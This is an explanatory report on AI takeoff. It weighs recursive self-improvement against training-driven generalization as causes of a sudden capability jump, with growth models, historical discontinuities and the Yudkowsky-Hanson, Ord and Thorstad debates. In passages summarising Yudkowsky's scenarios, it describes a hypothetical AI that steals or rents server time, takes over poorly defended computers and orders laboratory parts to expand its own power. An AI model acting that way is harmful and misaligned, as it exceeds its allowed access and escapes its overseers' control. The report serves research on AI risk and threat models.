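# Sudden jumps in AI capability: self-modification and generalization as rival explanations

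## What are the two explanations for a sudden jump in AI capability?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and how smooth it would be. Some expect a sudden jump, from systems that people can still manage to systems that outperform people at nearly everything.

The two main explanations for a sudden jump in AI capability are self-modification and generalization. In the first, AI systems improve their own design, and each improvement helps them find the next. In the second, ordinary training can produce general thinking skills that work even in fields the system never trained in. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same people have defended both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, was already drawing on both in 2008.

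### Training, generalization and alignment

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. The connections between the units have strengths, called weights. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model makes mistakes on examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better.

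A toy network might have a single weight, 3, and multiply its input by that weight, so an input of 2 gives an output of 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16. A slightly larger weight would reduce the error, so the training procedure raises the weight, say to 3.8. The output becomes 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Training a real network repeats this kind of correction an enormous number of times, often across billions of weights at once. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the result, for example by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones.

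In the toy example, the network only multiplies, and a separate program, which people wrote, changes the weight. Large models do not edit themselves either. A separate program changes their weights during training, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A model can influence a later model only indirectly, such as by writing code that its developers use in the next round of training.

Generalization is success on material that was not in the training data. Training is meant to produce some generalization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that has processed enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry to recognize a new poem in that style and produce another. The dispute about takeoff concerns generalization between much less similar tasks, such as from solving mathematics problems to designing drugs or running a company.

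Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. It has to generalize too, since a system that behaves well in situations its training covered may behave differently in others. Ability and good behavior do not necessarily carry over to new situations to the same extent.

### Fast progress and discontinuous progress

"Sudden" can mean that progress is very fast or that it breaks with the earlier trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (Sammy Martin, 2020) separates these meanings using a definition from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects a continuous takeoff. Christiano describes AI as another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth already under way, "a further increase in rate but not a discontinuity". In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. World economic output over the past 10,000 years roughly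 fits such a curve. Even the industrial revolution, which looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia, lies on it.

Martin counts progress as discontinuous only if it switches to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or in how quickly they improve. Progress along a single accelerating curve does not count, however steep the curve gets.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to measure the size of a sudden jump. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied past technologies for clues about AI, extends the earlier trend, calculates how many years that trend would have needed to reach the new result, and subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new result of 800 is then 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity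 of 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of past progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred.

Three invented series show how this works:

| Year | Steady doubling | Doubling that speeds up | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | 32,768 |

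The series that doubles steadily never departs from its trend. The single-step series doubles eleven times in year 5, when its trend predicted one doubling. That is eleven years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is ten years, just enough to count as substantial. The series that speeds up ends at the same number, but its discontinuity is only one year. It doubled once in the first year, twice in the second, and so on, which makes ten doublings by year 4, or an average of two and a half a year. The five doublings of year 5 therefore equal two years of past progress, one year more than the trend predicted.

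The two series have the same value in year 5, but an observer could have told them apart in year 3, when one was at 64 and the other at 8.

Growth can accelerate much more sharply than this without a sudden jump. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses a toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. In the model, the speed becomes infinite at the end of year four, but each doubling follows from the last by the same rule, with no break in the curve.

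Some technologies have improved in sudden jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 37 technological trends. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached around 4,500. Grace counts ten events that clearly put some metric more than a century ahead of its trend. This count doesn't show how often technologies jump in general, because the researchers looked for cases that people already suspected of being discontinuous. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, judges that jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate are rare. It finds no convincing argument that AI will be an exception, though it treats the question as open.

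A weakness of this measure is that it depends on which trend someone chooses. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Against a linear or exponential trend in ship size, it was about 400 years early. But the sizes of British warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general, had followed a curve closer to a hyperbola. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, so most of the apparent jump was an acceleration that the simpler curves didn't include.

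The measure can also miss Martin's other kind of discontinuity, a sudden change in rate. If a quantity has doubled every year and abruptly starts to quadruple every year, the first quadrupling is only one year ahead of trend. It may take several more data points to distinguish this break from a curve that was bending upward all along.

### The two accounts

Human researchers and the training procedures they write currently improve AI. On the self-modification account, the jump comes when AI takes over this work. Each gain in ability then also makes AI better at improving AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The very rapid growth it might drive is called an intelligence explosion, a term the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. Yudkowsky's version began with a "seed AI" that would repeatedly rewrite its own code. Recent usage is broader, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence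 Explosions* includes AI that builds an entirely new system as well as AI that edits its own files.

A loop of this kind is not automatically a discontinuity. AI Impacts points out that each step would be only a little faster than the last, although the result might look much like a jump to humans. Martin similarly concludes that a discontinuity requires self-improvement to go abruptly from impossible to possible. If AI instead speeds up research slightly, then somewhat more, then a great deal, the outcome resembles the middle series in the table.

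On the generalization account, capability can jump without any change in how the system is improved. Researchers run the same kind of training procedure, but at some point it produces ways of thinking that are useful almost everywhere, and the system becomes capable in many new fields at about the same time. Nate Soares named this scenario the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that alignment would not carry over along with the abilities, and he explained in a footnote that he did not mean recursive self-improvement, which he regarded as only one possible route to the same outcome.

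One of Grace's cases is a steady process with an abrupt result. Airplanes gained speed and range year by year after 1903, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane could first fly that far. It crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. The record jumped because range had passed the 1,600 miles or so that the crossing required, which made the speed planes had already gained count, and not because aircraft engineering had suddenly changed its methods. We can't infer from the history of aviation whether general thinking has a similar threshold.

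### Before or after general AI

Neither account, as stated so far, specifies when the jump would happen. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) distinguishes two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. "Sudden emergence" is the hypothesis that AI systems will be mostly inconsequential until AGI abruptly appears. "Explosive aftermath" is the hypothesis that once AGI exists, AI will improve extremely quickly to a level far above human ability. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* calls these a discontinuity *to* AGI and a discontinuity *from* AGI, and notes that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which one they mean.

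In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that the classic arguments tend to rest on what he calls the "brain in a box" scenario. In this scenario, the world goes from having only narrow AI systems of little consequence to having one system with abilities much like a person's, over perhaps a day or a month. The arguments are mostly about what happens after that jump and include little defense of the jump itself.

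He sketches an alternative in which AI systems master more tasks each year and individual systems slowly become more general. On that path, the first system able to do everything a person can might already be far better than people at most of it. Earlier AI systems would also have changed the world a great deal by then.

Self-modification corresponds only loosely to the explosive aftermath, and generalization to sudden emergence, because either could contribute to both. A self-improvement loop needs AI that is good at AI research, which AI Impacts observes could come well before anyone recognizes a system as human-level in general. Self-improvement would then help produce AGI. And if a system suddenly acquired general thinking skills, there would be no particular reason for its abilities to stop at the human level.

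### What depends on the source of the jump

Self-modification can produce a sudden jump only if AI becomes good at AI research and each improvement makes enough further improvements possible to keep the process going. Generalization can produce a jump without either condition, but only if many fields share skills, training finds those skills, and they become useful in many fields close together. The timing matters because a system that mastered one new field every year would be improving gradually.

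The warning signs would probably differ too. A self-improvement loop should be visible while it is still weak, as AI does a growing share of AI research and progress speeds up. A threshold in general thinking could come with less warning, because the training procedure would look the same before and after it.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual takeoff as leaving time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, while a sudden one would come with little warning. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that with gradual progress, people would probably see small alignment failures before catastrophic ones. He did not think that warning would be enough on its own, and cited climate change as a problem people saw coming and still handled badly. According to AI Impacts, a discontinuity would also make it easier for a single party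 to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Evidence against one explanation may not count against the other. If AI systems took over AI research and the gains stopped after a few rounds, that would be strong evidence against self-modification as the source of a jump, but hardly any evidence against generalization, which doesn't depend on AI doing the research. If AI abilities stayed close to whatever training covered, that would be strong evidence against generalization. It would be weaker evidence against self-modification, because developers can train systems directly for AI research. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, which is a reason to doubt both explanations.

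## How would a system that rewrites itself produce a jump?

In 1965, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which would make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

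The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because improvements can continue forever while their total stays small. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. No successor, however many generations later, would be more than about 21% better than the original. If every generation were instead 10% better than the last, the hundredth successor would be almost 14,000 times better than the original. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis.

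### Seed AI and the 2008 argument

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a later remark in which he agreed with a description of it as an AI with general problem-solving ability slightly above the human level, which starts designing better AIs and soon leaves people far behind. A seed AI could start much closer to human ability and gain further ability by improving itself, whereas Good's machine had to surpass everyone at everything before the explosion began.

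In 2008 Yudkowsky defended this idea in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky's most relevant post, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), begins with improvers that stay roughly the same. Natural selection worked the same way while it improved our ancestors' brains, and the brain kept its basic design while humans built up knowledge. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would be improving the thing that makes the improvements.

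Yudkowsky compares the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. A $100 bond at 5% pays $250 in interest over 50 years if the owner spends each payment. If the owner reinvests every payment at the same rate, the interest comes to about $1,047.

He argued that when a process of improvement feeds back on itself, it should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM". Progress at a pace people would find normal would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought an AI was unlikely to pass through this "soft takeoff keyhole".

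Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively, because of all the bottlenecks, windfalls and insights involved. Phil Goetz, a commenter, asked how he could then rule out a takeoff of six months while allowing one of an hour or a day. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's exact path differs from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit Earth. He argued that most possible speeds are much slower or much faster than human affairs, and said he was predicting only that AI would fall outside the narrow range in between.

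This answer is less convincing for the start of a takeoff than for its end. Goetz pointed out that humans would do all the work of improving the AI until it became very intelligent, possibly for many years, so early progress would be limited to human speeds. Another commenter objected that a bond earning compound interest neither peters out nor explodes. It grows by the same percentage every year, and that percentage can be anything. Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI to follow such a regular curve, since a smarter AI should also get better at finding improvements, like a bond whose interest rate rises with the balance. Whether this produces a jump depends on how quickly the rate rises and whether the growing difficulty of the work cancels out the increase.

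*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it think more or better, and it can invest that thinking again. The returns are how much it gains for the thinking it invests. The paper presents their size as an open problem.

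### What has to be true

A sudden jump by this route has at least five premises:

- The system is good enough at AI design to find improvements that its makers have missed.
- It has access to its own design, or can build a successor.
- Returns don't fade. Each gain in ability makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one.
- Computing power and experiments don't become a bottleneck.
- Each round of improvement is short.

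Yudkowsky had a reason to expect AI to become good at AI design early: it might have a sense suited to code, which humans lack. In *Hard Takeoff*, he suggests that a person writing code is like someone without a visual cortex painting a picture pixel by pixel. After the first AI systems that could write useful code had appeared, Christiano replied that they learned to program with much the same styles and tools as people, and seemed likely to reach human level at programming at about the same time as at other work. If so, there would be no long period in which AI was very good at improving itself but poor at everything else.

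An AI's access to its own design looked simpler in 2008 than it does now. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* with the username luzr predicted that a working AI's code would be fairly small and already well optimized, and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. Such an AI might understand its own network no better than people understand their brains. This is a fair description of today's neural networks. Another commenter replied that an AI doesn't have to edit itself if it can write a better AI, whether or not anyone calls the result "self". The argument for a jump can still work this way, but each improvement would take longer, because a program might edit its own code in minutes, while training a large model from scratch takes far more time.

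Direct access to the weights might not help much. According to *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, a system that could change its own weights would still have to work out which ones to change, a problem that training procedures already solve. The system could also choose its own practice problems, but unusually instructive ones are hard to find. According to the post, either ability would probably bring only a modest gain. The post doesn't address whether large numbers of automated researchers could achieve more.

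### The reproduction number

Yudkowsky uses a number from nuclear physics to reason about fading returns. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. For AI, the reproduction number k is the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

If k is 0.8, one improvement leads to 0.8 more on average, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The sum 1 + k + k² + ... equals 1/(1−k), so the original improvement yields 5 in total, counting itself. At k = 0.95, it yields 20. When k is below 1, the process always dies out unless someone keeps adding new improvements. If k is 1.05, each round of improvements is 5% larger than the last, and after 100 rounds the size of a round has grown to about 130 times what it was at the start.

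A loop with k below 1 can still be valuable because it multiplies improvements from outside. If human researchers kept supplying improvements and k stayed at 0.8, the total would settle at five times what they supplied. The first nuclear reactor behaved this way on December 2, 1942, as the physicist Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each step but the last, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. After the last step, k was above 1 and the level kept climbing.

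The reactor also shows why the length of a round matters. Its k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, so Fermi had plenty of time to shut it down, which he did after 28 minutes. The doubling was so slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. The "prompt" neutrons, which emerged immediately, had a k of only 0.9946 on their own. In a pile where the prompt neutrons alone had a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,160 rounds in either pile, so the difference in speed comes entirely from the length of a round.

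The same arithmetic applies to AI. At k = 1.05, the improvements multiply 130-fold over a hundred rounds. That takes a little over three months if each round lasts a day, and 25 years if each lasts three months. Only the faster process would look like an explosion.

Yudkowsky outlines three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because most search problems require exponentially more work for each further gain. If the return on work is its base-10 logarithm, an AI that invests 1,000 units gets back 3. It can then invest 1,003 units, but this returns only 3.0013, so further reinvestment adds almost nothing.

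In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. Economic growth speeds up as AI systems gradually take over more of the world's mental work, until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. The AI rewrites its software or gets far more computing power by renting or stealing time on existing servers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. By the time these quick gains run out, it is intelligent enough to find others, such as designing molecular machinery and ordering the parts from laboratories by email.

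Christiano disagrees that k = 1 marks a turning point. He thinks people can build even very weak systems with k above 1, and that the important question is how long a system takes to make a given kind of improvement. He expects k to exceed 1 well before takeoff, while AI progress is still slow by human standards and gradually accelerating. Yudkowsky's own combustion scenario supports this view. In it, the world economy's steady growth over many decades already implies a k slightly above 1, yet people did not experience an intelligence explosion in the twentieth century.

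Yudkowsky did account for time, since his explosion scenario specifies a *prompt* k. But the objection still weakens the idea of a critical point at which self-improvement suddenly takes off. Crossing k = 1 changes the eventual outcome, but if the rounds are long, the effect may be barely noticeable for years.

### The growth equation

Counting improvements treats them all as equal and k as fixed. Most recent models instead use an equation for the speed of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the standard form, which in this report's notation is

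dA/dt = cAʳ

Here A is some measure of the AI's ability and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant c sets the pace, and r describes how strongly progress responds to ability. If r is 1, a system twice as able improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, a system twice as able improves more than twice as fast.

The table starts from A = 1 and sets c at 0.693 a year, so that ability doubles every year when r is 1.

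| r | First doubling | Each later doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.11 years | 23% longer | 34 years | 303 years |
| 1 | 1 year | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.93 years | 13% shorter | 5.4 years | 6.8 years |

The first doubling times in the three cases differ by only about two months, so early measurements would hardly distinguish them. With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.2 years, at which point A becomes infinite in the model.

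The row for r = 0.7 doesn't fit the 2008 argument well. The system improves itself forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so it neither stops nor explodes. Whether this counts as slow depends on c. If everything ran a hundred times faster, ten doublings would take four months instead of 34 years.

Economists have a way of breaking r into parts. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord adapts, one part, λ, measures how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if doubling their number produces less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work. The other, β, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If researchers are AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many of them run. The exponent then comes out as

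r = 1 + λ − β

so growth accelerates in percentage terms whenever λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives the 1.2 in the table, and a β of 0.9 gives the 0.7.

The step from more efficient software to more AI researchers is open to dispute. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper defending the singularity hypothesis, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. A critic of the paper doubted both this and the assumption that AI researchers would have the same attributes as human ones.

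Much of this literature, including work by the researcher Tom Davidson and his co-authors, uses r differently, for the returns to software research. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* defines these returns by the effect of doubling the number of researchers. If software efficiency also doubles, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples, they are 2. In the symbols above, this is λ divided by β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Davidson's r is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but they differ on how much. Putting Davidson's 1.5 into the growth equation would make each doubling 29% shorter than the last, when the right figure is 13%.

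### Why the length of a round limits the explosion

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. But real improvements come in steps, because an AI must finish designing, training or modifying a system before the result can contribute anything. Ord (August 2026) calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

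In an especially explosive case, the rate of improvement equals the square of A. If A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the improvement instead arrives once a year, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after successive rounds. This growth is spectacular, but A is finite after every round. As long as rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit into any period, so no rate of improvement per round can produce an asymptote.

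The generation time must therefore approach zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Rounds that halve in length each time, as in Solomonoff's toy model, meet this condition. Rounds that last one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total length has no limit, so infinitely many can never fit into a finite time. About 12,000 would fit into the first ten years. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs only if the total time for all the rounds is finite and A keeps growing past every limit. Adding one unit of ability per round is sufficient if the rounds shrink fast enough. If they shrink too slowly, even large gains per round will not produce an asymptote.

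Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might redesign the software that manages its own prompts and tools in seconds, but he expects the gains from any such short loop to run out quickly if everything else stays fixed. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

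He suggests that a takeoff might instead go through several phases. Progress would start on an exponential curve at the speed of human research. It would accelerate as AI takes over the work and rounds get shorter, then settle on a much steeper exponential once the rounds can't shrink further. Eventually it would level off.

Few if any researchers expect literally infinite progress. Ord notes that even Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the idea of a technological singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely in a finite world. The result matters more for how people interpret evidence. If an AI's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, an analyst using the standard equation might conclude that progress was heading for an asymptote, but the pattern is equally compatible with growth that never reaches one.

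Progress could still be worryingly fast without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring the progress that would otherwise take a decade.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson has doubted since 2008 that a self-improving system would race ahead of everyone else. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects a gradual revolution like the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many people improve many technologies, each of which becomes a starting point for others.

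In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped to make better tools, and sometimes a group of them improves very quickly, but such episodes usually end soon. He counts no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

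Hanson's test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. According to Hanson, making most tools effective takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

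Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. It gave engineers better tools but didn't improve their brains. He argued that a loop's strength depends on how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it, or changes its structure. He later made the more general point that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's basic algorithms.

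Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, suggests a way to think about the strength of a feedback loop. Chip designers use computers, so one could say that progress in computing already contributes to further progress. The test is how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had only 1998 computers, or speed up if they had computers from 2018, ten years after the post. If their pace would not change much, the loop exists but is not driving progress.

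Hanson was not persuaded that AI systems would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a clever team with a head start doesn't automatically extend its lead, but it is weaker evidence about a loop without people, since human thinking was the part of Engelbart's loop that never got faster.

Large numbers of automated researchers might also supply the thousands of small insights. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This would answer Hanson's point about the size of the community, but it wouldn't restore the case for a jump, because progress made of thousands of small insights tends to be smooth even when it is fast.

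### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that self-improvement will then continue at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so defenders of the claim need unusually strong evidence.

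Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections that Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion. Ord's partial answer is that a model of explosive growth can be useful without holding forever, as long as it fits a substantial stretch of the curve. That leaves open Thorstad's question of how long the stretch would be for AI.

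Thorstad's best-supported objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept doubling the power of its chips only by spending far more. Thorstad thinks the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove it.

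The loop could still accelerate, because AIs doing the research can multiply as the technology improves. At one doubling every two years, chip power doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over that time, so each doubling took about 15% more effort than the one before. If every doubling of chip power had also doubled the amount of research, as it might if computers did the research, effort would have grown much faster than difficulty. This calculation overstates the case for an explosion, since it ignores duplicated work and the time required to build factories, but it shows that declining research productivity is compatible with accelerating progress. The same comparison appears in the growth equation as β against λ. Eth and Davidson estimate that recent gains in AI software have probably outpaced the growth in research effort, though *The Software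 Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* describes the data and models behind such estimates as flawed.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If a process has ten equally long parts and nine become instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Some parts of AI research are hard to speed up, including experiments, training runs, and the production of energy and chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments and training require, so both could keep getting faster on the same hardware, though they call this only a plausible way around the problem. A bottleneck can also rule out unlimited acceleration and still allow a takeoff much too fast for people to manage. Thorstad's own example leaves room for a tenfold acceleration, the same factor that Ord uses to illustrate dangerously fast progress without an explosion.

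Physical limits are a stronger objection to improvements in hardware than in software. The smallest transistors were already only about ten times the width of an atom when Thorstad wrote, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Eth and Davidson avoid the hardware limits by assuming that hardware doesn't improve and asking how much progress better software alone could produce. Software progress must have a ceiling too, and Ord points out that it could be well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because the available training data lacks information that some skills depend on.

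Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains.

Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, however. Ord notes that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess skill, are logarithms of a player's strength. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years is improving linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. No one knows which scale is right for intelligence. For a self-improvement loop, it is more useful to know how much faster AI research goes when the researchers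 get better, which chess ratings don't measure.

The case for an explosion has a similar weakness. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing much. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation.

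### The threshold inside the argument

Even if all these objections fail and AI systems can improve themselves with growing returns, the loop alone would accelerate progress without producing a discontinuity. Eth and Davidson state that the software intelligence explosion they describe does not depend on a discontinuous jump in ability. Ordinary improvements feeding back into AI research would be enough.

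A sudden jump would occur only if the reproduction number, k, went from almost zero to above 1 in a short time. If k rose slowly from zero, the loop would multiply human work by 2 when k reached 0.5, by 5 at 0.8, by 10 at 0.9 and by 20 at 0.95. With rounds short enough for these gains to build up, AI progress would already be many times faster than before by the time k passed 1, and people would see a curve bending upward instead of a sudden break.

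*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* finds this assumption in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of takeoff. Bostrom's curve bends sharply when AI matches people in all areas, and again when AI does most of the work of improving itself. Earlier help from weaker AI systems would make both bends more gradual. An AI that can do everything a human researcher can do must also be able to improve AI, so the argument for self-improvement gives a latest date for rapid growth to begin, but no reason to expect slow growth until then.

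Goetz raised much the same problem in 2008. If people add and improve an AI's mental skills one at a time, he wrote, self-improvement will begin gently. If no explosion happens until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook, people might have "years or decades of warning".

*Hard Takeoff* does offer reasons why the ability might arrive suddenly, including a windfall of computing power. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that the changes it has planned would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great deal of computing power. Even if 10,000 times as much computing made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five. Every later improvement would also run on far more hardware, which would make it more likely to lead to others. This could raise k from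 below 1 to above 1 without any new insight, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

A sudden 10,000-fold increase in computing power seems less likely today, because developers already train the leading models on huge clusters of chips. An AI that started on such a cluster would have much less room to expand than one that started on a thousand ordinary processors.

The other reason is insight. Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity when an AI understands how to do AI theory the way human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and not just its own source code. He thought this ability would probably appear around the time the system's architecture could handle roughly what people can, though he admitted he was relying on an intuition he didn't fully trust.

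In this version of the argument, human programmers would produce a sudden gain in general thinking, perhaps with some help from an earlier, slower cascade of self-improvement. That gain explains why there is a threshold, after which self-modification would make progress very fast.

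## How could training alone produce a jump?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a sudden gain in general thinking sets off the self-improvement loop. In June 2022, Soares argued that such a gain could be dangerous without the loop. He expects that some team will eventually train an AI that works well far outside its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. It would probably not need specific training for its most skilled feats, just as people reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

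### The attractor well

Soares's argument starts with skills that are useful across different training tasks. A system learning to find bugs in programs and one learning to plan chemical reactions will both do better if they can break a problem into parts, notice when two beliefs conflict and check a guess before relying on it. Soares calls these "instrumental lessons" because accurate and useful thinking helps with almost any goal.

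He then argues that the lessons share a simple structure, much as facts about counting do. If four people empty their bags of apples onto a table and divide the apples equally, each person's share is the total divided by four, however many apples each bag held. Someone who had memorized the answers for thousands of combinations couldn't solve one that wasn't on the list, but someone who had learned to add and divide could solve any of them, and could do the same with other objects.

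Training may produce this structure without anyone intending it. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate by the researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation. False beliefs and bad methods of forming beliefs both lead to wrong predictions. Training corrects whatever causes the wrong predictions, so it keeps pushing the system toward better ways of thinking.

Soares describes the result as an "attractor well". He thinks training on many different sets of tasks leads to the same general methods of thinking, just as a ball placed almost anywhere on the side of a hollow rolls toward the bottom. The sharp left turn is the system sliding into the well. Soares thinks this is how natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight. He also thinks a system doesn't have to slide far to do impressive things, since people are much more capable than chimpanzees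 even though human thinking is far from ideal.

None of this requires the system to work on its own design. Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean reaching intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous. He sets recursive self-improvement aside in a footnote because, he writes, people can't recursively improve their own minds, "and we outstrip the rest of the animals pretty handily".

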